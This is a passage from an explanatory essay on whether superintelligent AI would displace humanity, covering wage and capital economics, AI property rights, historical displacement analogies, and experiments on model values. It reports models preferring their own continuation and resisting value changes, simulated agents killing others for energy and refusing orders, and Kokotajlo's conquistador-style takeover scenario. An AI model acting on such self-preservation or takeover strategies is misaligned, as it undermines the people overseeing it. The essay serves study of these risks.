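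In a later version of their slides, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) describe the view that human labour will be redundant once AI can do everything people can. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, disputes the word "redundant". In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any job and that the total amount of compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, people still earn wages because each hour of human work frees up compute for another use.

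Restrepo separates essential work, such as producing energy, which growth cannot continue without, from "supplementary" work, such as live performance, which could stay at its present level while the economy grew. He shows that computers eventually do some of every essential kind of work, so people would not keep any essential job to themselves through comparative advantage. If only humans produced energy, for example, the supply would stop growing and hold back everything else, which would make it worth moving compute into energy production.

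If all work is essential, total output approaches a simple sum:

output = A × (Q + C)

Let Q be the economy's compute, C the compute needed to replace every human worker, and A the output of one unit of compute. A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that worker, so labour's share of output is C ÷ (Q + C). Workers receive half of all income when Q equals C and 1% when Q is 99 times C, although their total pay is the same in both cases. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would replace them.

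Restrepo estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that all of today's computers combined do about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains do at least several thousand times as many calculations as the world's computers. If computers reached the long-run limit he cites, 10^54 calculations a second, labour's share of income would be too small to notice.

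He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what people produce now. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which contradicts the assumption that markets already use everyone efficiently. Some people's wages could still fall a long way, because the result applies only to the total. In a version of the model where AI also does science, technology keeps improving, and his equations imply that wages rise without limit while labour's share goes to zero.

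This result differs from Hanson's and from the $0.80 example because Restrepo's proof assumes that human skill and compute are the only scarce things in the economy. He acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs land or energy, because the workers in the AI-free zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of such resources. He also shows that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and remarks that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own little besides their labour, so a rise in rents would not help them.

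Wages could also fall abruptly. If AI companies have plenty of compute and are waiting only for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly lower the wages of the people whose work it automates. Smith describes a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, people who can do the remaining human tasks earn a premium until machines take over the last one, when their wages fall sharply but not to zero.

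### Living on capital

If people could no longer live on wages, they could live on rents, dividends and government payments. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by economist Philip Trammell and technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, examines how well that might work. Trammell and Patel argue that capital has needed workers in the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. They argue that robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to the owners of capital would approach 100%.

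Ownership is very unequal. In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which plays no part in making robots or chips. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to bring in modern equipment for underused workers to operate.

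People could still have enough to live on under extreme inequality, though. If output per person grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax on output, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. That would be plenty to live on if food and housing prices did not rise too far. The people in danger would be those with no property and no government support.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because a government would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to make them work hard. But the owners of capital could move it abroad. If an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, it takes most of a decade at an interest rate of 5% to have twice as much there as in the other. At 100%, it takes no more than a year. Land and other natural resources cannot move, but they account for only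 about 5% of world income, so taxing them could not make up for very unequal ownership of everything else, though it might still prevent destitution.

All of this assumes that someone enforces people's property rights and their claims on the state. In one theory, ordinary people won the vote because industry needed their labour, and they could lose it when industry no longer does. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which AI might spread widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They hope for a system in which people have enough power to demand a say but not enough to cause a global catastrophe.

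A reader's comment below their essay gives two good reasons to doubt this. A virus threatens humans far more than it threatens a state run on computers. And if people could hold the state to ransom, the state would have a strong motive to reduce their numbers or confine them. The same reader expects AIs to end up owning the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment sooner than people would.

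Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and can commit their heirs to doing the same. An AI that could own property might do all of these better than any human family, except start out rich. It need not retire or die, and it could spend almost nothing on itself.

### Property and contracts for AIs

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein nevertheless want to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that if AIs had goals that conflict with ours and lacked these rights, each side would have reason to strike first. Humans would want to switch off or retrain the AIs, and the AIs would want to disable the humans before that happened. This argument doesn't depend on whether the AIs deserve rights for their own sake.

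Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for humans whatever the AIs do, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both would prefer peace.

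Salib and Goldstein's solution is to make peace worth more. If AIs can own things and enforce contracts, the two sides can make many small trades over a long period, which an attack would end. Suppose trade adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace, for a total of 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 5, so neither side gains by striking first. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. With these numbers, each side keeps the peace as long as it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to attack.

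They argue that a law against needlessly harming AIs, like the laws that protect some animals, would do little by itself. It would not create this stream of gains, so AIs would have less reason to believe that humans would stick to it.

The argument is strongest while humans have a lot to sell. If trade with humans added only 1 to the AIs' payoff, peace would be worth 4 to them and attack 5, and the dilemma would return. Restrepo's model implies that human work would become a tiny part of the economy. People's property might too, so the gain from seizing it could also shrink. Peace through trade therefore depends on whether the value of people's work to AIs, plus what AIs would lose by using force, exceeds the value of the land and energy people use.

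Commenters on the version of Yudkowsky's essay posted to the forum LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, disagree about that cost. One says that war usually costs more than trade, even between very unequal countries, and that some countries with almost no army are not invaded. The same commenter says AIs would develop inside an existing legal system and, unlike animals, could sign contracts, so they might simply get rich within it. Another asks who would enforce those contracts against beings far more capable than any court. A third describes an economy in which AIs produce everything and humans collect an income from it. This commenter argues that the AIs would all gain by agreeing to stop paying, and might easily reach such an agreement.

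AIs that own property would have some reason to defend the laws that protect it, since a rule that let them rob humans might later let stronger AIs rob them. But they could also choose to respect only the property of other AIs. Hendrycks would add that people who grant AIs rights give up some of their freedom to decide which AIs to keep. Salib and Goldstein's proposal may make an early war less likely but also make it easier for AIs to outgrow people peacefully.

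### The price of sparing Earth

Some optimists say that humans need not trade with superintelligent AIs or be able to resist them, because the solar system is so large that AIs would not need Earth. Yudkowsky wrote his essay to rebut this claim. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so the AIs would lose only that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky says an AI that did not care about humans would have no more reason to give up the sunlight than Arnault has to give you $77.

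Comparative advantage does not help here. Humans could offer to work in exchange for sunlight, but the AIs would accept only if human work were worth more to them than what they could do with the sunlight themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could make better use of it than a superintelligence. He notes that horses' work was not always worth the hay they needed to live.

His conclusion also depends on at least some AIs seeking all the energy they can get. He argues that companies will keep building more ambitious AIs because these are more profitable, and that training an AI on harder problems makes it more tenacious. A reply on LessWrong gives HexHex, a program trained to win the board game Hex, as a counterexample. HexHex does not try to finish a game quickly once a win is assured, and its developers had difficulty training it to do so. This shows that an AI can be very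 good at a task without being greedy about everything, but a single greedy AI might be enough to use up the sunlight.

The most important reply is that an AI might care about humans slightly. Yudkowsky's commenters cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for this view, and note that Carl Shulman largely agrees with him. Arnault does give to charity, and one commenter puts his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another replies that he doesn't give it to you. But humans would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a stranger's request. AIs might also have the resources of many other stars, so Earth's sunlight would be a far smaller fraction of what they had than one in 2.2 billion.

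Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared could save humanity using few resources. He points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need only 800 gigawatts. Some commenters discuss an AI that gives a trillionth of its weight to human preferences. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, which is hundreds of times what human bodies need but less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that devoted that much energy to humans could keep everyone alive in artificial habitats while letting forests and oceans freeze.

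Humans might not survive even if the AIs let Earth keep its full sunlight, because waste heat from a Dyson sphere might overheat the planet unless the AIs shielded it. The AIs would also have to leave Earth's metal and rock unused, and some commenters doubt that an AI that cared only a little about humans would do all of this. One adds that an AI with slight concern for humans might equally feel slight spite towards them, or some pleasure in exercising power over them.

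## Historical and biological comparisons: what happened when one group displaced another

In July 2026 Elon Musk told *The Economist* that AI would probably surpass the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years. He compared the growing gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees and said it was "hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge", Teslarati reports. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes a similar point when he asks for examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He offers one himself, a baby controlling its mother.

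In Hinton's exception, evolution made mothers care about their babies, so the more intelligent party's motives can matter more than the gap in intelligence. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas developers train AIs and try, with mixed success, to shape their motives.

*Analogy bank for AI safety* explains that such comparisons infer that A has a property because B has it and A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways. It is hard to know which similarities are relevant. The paper recommends the criticism of AI analogies by Matthew Barnett, who thinks people often choose a comparison for the picture it evokes. For example, he asks why the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra once likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might tear your face off as an adult, rather than a golden retriever.

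Barnett accepts that an analogy can explain an idea or show that an outcome is possible. He says that showing the outcome is likely requires collecting all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way. One critic replies that Barnett's own forecast, in which AIs develop within human society and mostly fit into it, also rests on intuitions about what the future will resemble. That is true, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee comparison more reliable. A comparison is useful as evidence only if the cause of the displacement would also operate between AIs and humans.

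### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had disappeared by about 38,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe and the Levant for perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 years. In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled the two populations in contact and found that Neanderthals could die out within 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years, if their mortality was only about 2% higher than that of modern humans.

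Zubrow's model shows that a small disadvantage would have been enough, but not that Neanderthals had one. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) assumes no disadvantage. In its simulation, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another replaces it, regardless of species. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may fill the gap instead.

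Modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually, because if every modern band in Europe dies out, more come from Africa, while the last Neanderthals have no one to replace them. If Europe has room for 100 bands, a newly settled band has about a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually take over the continent. But if 500 bands try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%.

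This process also fits the archaeological dates. Kolodny and Feldman assumed the two species overlapped for 12,000 years and found that chance could explain the timing for a wide range of population sizes. With 5,000 people living in bands of 50, for example, they would reject chance as an explanation only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. They also modelled Neanderthals migrating into Africa. When Africa had ten times as many bands and equal numbers migrated each way, Neanderthals won only about 10% of the time.

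They argue that we cannot tell from the replacement alone which of the two species was more capable, or whether it mattered. They do not claim that the two were equally capable. Other models also explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without competition. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* finds that the ordinary hazards of a small population could have been enough to wipe them out. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes something closer to a merger than a conquest, in which small groups of immigrants arrive repeatedly and absorb the Neanderthals through interbreeding.

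Unlike Neanderthals, humans today are too numerous, at eight billion, to be endangered by inbreeding or a run of bad luck. Neanderthals and modern humans also lived in much the same way, so they competed for nearly everything, whereas AIs and humans share only some needs. In the competition equations, the amount of overlap largely determines whether the weaker group survives. The one-way arrival of modern humans in Neanderthal territory may be a closer parallel to AI. If developers keep releasing powerful AIs, people will have to stay in control every time, because AIs would need to take permanent control only once.

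### South American mammals

Hans Moravec thought that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought this claim to a wide audience by quoting it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec's example was South America, which was an island continent until a land bridge formed at Panama about three million years ago. In his account, mammals from the north then took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. He expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market.

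The exchange was lopsided. Almost half of South America's living mammals descend from northern immigrants, while only about 10% of North America's descend from southern ones. But palaeontologists now doubt that superior northern mammals simply drove out southern ones. Moravec's marsupial "tigers" were sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of marsupials. According to The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin*, the sparassodonts and the native hoofed mammals had largely disappeared before their supposed competitors arrived, and the two sides probably never met. The northern carnivores spread into territory that already had almost no predators.

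*No evidence for niche competition in the extinction*, a 2024 study of South America's sabre-toothed predators, reaches a compatible result, as its title suggests. But it also gives a reason to keep the question open, because some northern carnivores arrived between nine and three million years ago, before the land bridge was complete, and sparassodonts began dying out faster in the same period. Søren Faurby, who co-wrote a 2020 study of the exchange, suspects that the northern carnivores were more efficient hunters, and Courthouse News quotes him suggesting that more specialised teeth or larger brains were the reason. If he is right, many southern mammals died out because predators ate them, rather than because they lost a competition for resources.

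Whatever the cause, the exchange took place over millions of years, and marsupials survived it. Opossums still live throughout South America and have spread as far north as Canada.

Moravec's general rule also risks being circular. If we call a species superior because it survived, inferior species lose by definition. Kolodny and Feldman make the same complaint about research on Neanderthals, much of which assumes that modern humans must have had an advantage and then looks for it.

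### Conquistadors

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses human conquests to argue that an AI could take over without god-like technology or more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and overthrew an empire of several million people in about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to come in peace, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons.

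Cortés defeated the Aztecs with a mostly native army, not with 500 men. By the final assault on their capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between humans, which one side wins with the help of AI advisers that end up as the real rulers.

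Several of Kokotajlo's readers objected that European diseases were mainly responsible for the conquests. He replies that smallpox struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. Pizarro is a weaker example, because the Incas were already suffering from a plague and a civil war, but Afonso had no help from an epidemic.

Disease mattered more after the conquests. Kokotajlo accepts that it reduced native populations in the Americas so much that they could not compete with arriving settlers. India had no comparable collapse, and the Portuguese held ports there without replacing the population. A small force could seize power through strategy and alliances, but replacing a population took epidemics and mass settlement. This suggests that it might be much easier for AI to disempower humanity than to drive it extinct.

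What happened to the existing society also depended on what the newcomers needed from it. In Mexico, the Spanish worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the British colonisation of Australia as another precedent for superintelligence. Settlers there mainly wanted land, so they had less reason than the Spanish to preserve the existing society. They seized the land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible.

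The Aztecs had never heard of Spaniards before the invasions began, whereas people build AIs, can test them before release, and run the power stations they depend on. Some societies that had warning did better. Japan faced much stronger Western navies in the 1850s and kept its independence by adopting Western technology. The conquistadors' victories are good evidence that a small force can win, but they are not evidence about whether an AI would try, because the conquistadors arrived already wanting gold and power.

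### Horses, chickens and other useful animals

Cars displaced horses because horses' work stopped being worth its cost, not through conflict or competition for food. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840. Railways increased the demand for them, because goods had to be hauled to and from the stations, and by 1915 there were about 26 million. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the hauling. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left, a fall of almost 90% in 45 years.

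The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human workers might follow the same path as horses. Human wages have a similar turning point in Hanson's model. But horses owned nothing, so they had no other income when their labour lost its value, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. People can own property, vote and choose whether to have children. The comparison is therefore most worrying if people lose those powers as well as their jobs.

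America's horse population has since recovered to around 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing horses. Some people might hope AIs would keep humans for similar reasons.

A species can become very numerous by being useful or likeable to humans. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than there would be if nobody ate them. Most chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks, although they could live for years. Dogs usually fare better because people want their company. But humans decide when both animals breed and often when they die. A future in which AIs kept humans as comfortable pets would not be human-centred, because AIs would have the same control over humans.

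In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) expects humans to remain useful to AI. He jokes that a cunning AI would persuade people to build data centres, mine rare earths and give it control of their weapons, while they believed that it was serving them. People are already doing these things, so he asks why an AI would want to get rid of such cheap and willing servants. He adds that AI works best in a cold vacuum and has little reason to want a wet planet.

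People build data centres today because other people pay them to, so we can infer little from this about what a superintelligence would need. Stock also imagines a century in which robots learn to do everything humans now do, after which humans would no longer be useful servants. His point about space is stronger, but AIs that didn't want the Earth might still block its sunlight, as Yudkowsky warns.

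### Would AIs trade with us if we don't trade with ants?

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they have misunderstood why, because ants could do plenty of valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, checking buildings for smoke or chasing other insects off crops. By her rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. An hour of light cleaning in the United States costs about $35.

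Humans can't trade with ants because they can't explain a deal to them. Ants may also lack the memory and lasting identity needed to keep a promise for even five minutes. If ants could understand even one offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AIs can already talk to people, so the communication barrier that prevents trade with ants would not stop AIs from trading with humans.

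This is a good answer to the claim that powerful beings never have any use for weak ones. But Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while AIs may eventually do everything humans can. Her argument also shows only that the two sides could reach an agreement. The people of Tlaxcala negotiated with Cortés and became his most important allies, but the Spanish later broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. A weaker party needs either a way to enforce the agreement or a stronger party that wants to keep it.

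The stronger party might not consider negotiating with the weaker one. Future of Life Institute (2024) gives the example of the Tecopa pupfish, which lived in Californian hot springs. Developers wanted the springs for a resort, and the fish died out as a side effect. People, unlike the pupfish, can decide whether to build the digital systems that might displace them.

### From single cases to base rates

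*AGI catastrophe and takeover* attempts something close to the exercise Barnett recommends. It collects many kinds of precedent for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the effects of newly capable species, dangerous inventions and defective products. Its estimates of the share of species that die out because a more capable one appears range from 0 to 67%. They cover large mammals lost after humans arrived and island birds lost after people introduced new mammals.

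The average depends heavily on the method. A weighted arithmetic mean gives 6.7%, while a weighted geometric mean, which a few high values affect much less, gives 0.5%. One reader asked about our closest relatives, whose needs most resembled ours. The author thought that *Homo sapiens* might have driven perhaps one of about 18 other human species extinct, but found the evidence too unclear to include.

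Across all the precedents, the author's starting estimates for human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control range from 5% to 60%. These ranges are wide largely because they depend on which cases one thinks AI resembles. Most species humans have met competed with us for little, so counting them all would make extinction look unlikely. If AIs came to need the same land and energy as people, large mammals would be a better guide, and many of them went extinct after humans arrived.

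## Experiments: how AI systems treat humans, other AIs and their own continuation

Historical comparisons depend on how closely AI resembles horses, Neanderthals or conquistadors, a problem researchers can avoid by testing AI systems directly. Most of these tests use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and give them choices that affect humans, other AIs or their own survival. The results are relevant to Hendrycks's predictions that AIs would cooperate more readily with one another than with people, and that selection would favour AIs that are hard to switch off.

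### Do language models favour each other's writing?

Economists test for discrimination by sending employers identical job applications under different names, such as Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding ones. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) adapted this design to language models in *AI–AI bias*. They showed a model two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item it would recommend. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) each wrote descriptions and judged those written by all five.

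A model might reasonably choose the description that contained more information, so the researchers tried to keep the content equal. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human text to a list of features without the sales talk, and the models wrote their advertisements from that list. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract and wrote their own. The researchers limited its length because the models otherwise wrote abstracts two or three times as long as the human ones. The film descriptions were less well controlled, since the models received only a title and a year.

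AI might write better advertisements even when the content is equal. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, to choose between the same kinds of text without knowing who had written them. They reasoned that if AI prose were a real sign of quality, people would respond to it too, so they counted as bias only the amount by which models chose AI text more often than people did.

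| Item | People chose GPT-4's text | Models chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

With GPT-3.5's texts the gap was 37 percentage points for products and 11 for papers, and it disappeared for films.

The experiment had only six human judges for each type of item, and they could say they had no preference, while the prompts told the models to pick an item. People's taste is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a careful reader might notice useful details that a shopper skips. The experiment supports the claim that models and people like different writing more strongly than the claim that the models' judgement is defective.

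Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues defended their choice of human texts in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025). They argued that these texts were written with skill or care, since shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics take trouble over their abstracts. That makes poor human writing a less likely explanation for the bias, but it doesn't show what the models were responding to.

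*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 21,828 choices from the original experiment to test whether models prefer their own writing, as might be expected if they recognised and favoured their own kind. After adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was and how often each judge chose AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The 95% interval was −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. Every judging model chose GPT-4's advertisements between 77% and 95% of the time. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text, so a large preference is unlikely in these models.

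Żatuchin cites earlier research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A shared preference for predictable text would explain the results without any loyalty between AIs. Such a preference differs from the help between relatives that Hendrycks discusses, because a person can also benefit from it by asking a chatbot to rewrite the advertisement.

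The order of the two texts also strongly affected the models' choices. In the runs where the researchers recorded it, position decided about 40% of the items for a typical model. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which keeps position from favouring either the human or the AI text but understates the preference between them. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the AI text in 90% of the rest. Its measured preference for AI text would be only 58%.

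### What the bias would do to a market

Suppose buyers always chose between an AI-written and a human-written advertisement for the same product, and the figures for GPT-4's product texts held. The AI-written advertisement would get 36% of sales if all the buyers chose for themselves, and 89% if they all left the choice to a language model. It would outsell the human-written one if more than about 26% of buyers left the choice to a model.

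Laurito and colleagues describe two ways this could harm people. If AI remains an assistant, anyone applying for a job or selling a product may have to pay for a good model to write the pitch. They call this a "gate tax", and it would fall hardest on people who can't afford the best models. In their more speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account and ordinary people can't use the best models. Those agents might come to deal mostly with one another. People who lost sales would have less capital to invest, and so would lose more sales later.

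Competition might correct the bias. The economist Gary Becker showed that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate lose out to those who don't. Similarly, a shopping assistant that picked worse products because of how their descriptions were written should lose customers to a better assistant. But customers would first have to notice the worse picks. And when two products are equally good, the assistant's choice harms only the seller it rejects.

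The five models date from 2023 and 2024. Żatuchin reanalysed their choices without testing newer models, so neither study measures the bias in models from 2026.

### Inferring values from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested more directly what models value. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or AIs gaining citizenship in Japan, and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

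They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is 84%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers.

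Such a scale may not fit a model's answers. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time, which is good evidence that their answers were not random.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility a model assigned to different amounts, N, of the same thing, such as lives saved in a given country. They used these curves to calculate how many units of one thing a model would exchange for another. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. The comparison between humans and AIs used quality-adjusted years of life, so it does not show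 that GPT-4o would let a person die to save an AI.

These exchange rates can make a modest preference look extreme. Suppose a is 0.3 for two countries, and saving one life in the first scores 0.69 higher than saving one in the second. If the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the first country about 75% of the time. But the exchange rate is e^(0.69 ÷ 0.3), or about ten lives in the second country for one in the first.

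Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value their own continuation. They scored each outcome by multiplying how much it would help an AI reproduce by how similar the copies would be to the original, much as Hamilton's rule weights help by relatedness. Most models' utilities were moderately correlated with this score, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. Reassuringly, larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force. The researchers say these results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

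### How much the answers depend on the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when it could also answer that it was neutral. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method can detect indifference without that option. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it picked whichever came first, which their method counts as a tie because it averages the results from both orders. GPT-4o consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

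This answers the objection that order effects make the choices meaningless, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o ranked lives under one format and called them equal under another. The forced choice may better predict what a system does when it has to allocate the last hospital bed, and the neutral option may better predict what it does when it can refuse. Neither is a direct measure of the model's real values. Small changes in wording can matter even in familiar moral problems. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that rewording dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several had effects of 69 to 100 percentage points.

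Mazeika and colleagues had checked that GPT-4o's preferences held when the prompt was translated or contained typing errors or unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

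The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, but the exchange rates did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings within the human life and self-preservation categories were among the least stable. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the models' preferences or only their guesses about what a user would want to read had changed.

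A model might also have stable preferences that don't affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini. They replicated the finding that forced choices are coherent, with the fitted scales predicting 94% of choices not used to fit them. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition.

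Models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. Blind AI judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect a difference in effort, since urging the models to try hard produced the better text 77% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' text won only 40.5% of comparisons against text they wrote with no stated cause.

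Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that a coherent ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict what a model will do. It does not show that models are indifferent to consequences. Most outcomes in the main test were lives saved, either of people of different nationalities or religions or of different animals, and a model could rank these consistently and still do good work for all of them. The outcomes also did not include an AI's survival.

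The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries but does not compare the value of human lives with that of AIs.

### Societies of AI agents

Other researchers observe many AI agents in a simulated world. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, controlled the agents. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, and an agent with no energy died. Reproducing took 150 units. Agents could see their surroundings and send messages to their neighbours, but nobody told them to survive.

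When food was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. When it was very scarce, agents running on some models killed others for their energy, and attack rates passed 80% in the strongest models. In another test, researchers told agents to cross a lethal zone to fetch treasure, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%.

The prompt explains part of this. It did not contain a survival goal, but it described the world and the available actions, and energy that runs down until a character dies is a familiar rule from computer games. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people, animals and game characters try to stay alive, so an agent may be playing the role it has learned to expect. To test this, researchers could keep the same rules but replace words like "energy" and "death" with neutral labels. If the agents stopped avoiding death, the original wording would explain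 most of their behaviour. But an AI that kills because its situation resembles a game is still dangerous if it can mistake a real situation for a game.

In a 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had AI agents play a donation game over ten generations. Recipients got twice what donors gave up, so everyone would be richer if everyone gave. After each generation the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while those running on GPT-4o did not.

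The experiment meets Lewontin's three conditions, because strategies vary, new agents inherit them and richer agents pass theirs on. The same selection rule produced different societies depending on which model ran the agents, so we cannot predict the result from competition alone. But every participant was an AI, so the experiment did not test whether AIs would cooperate with humans.

### Self-replication, and the step from tests to the long run

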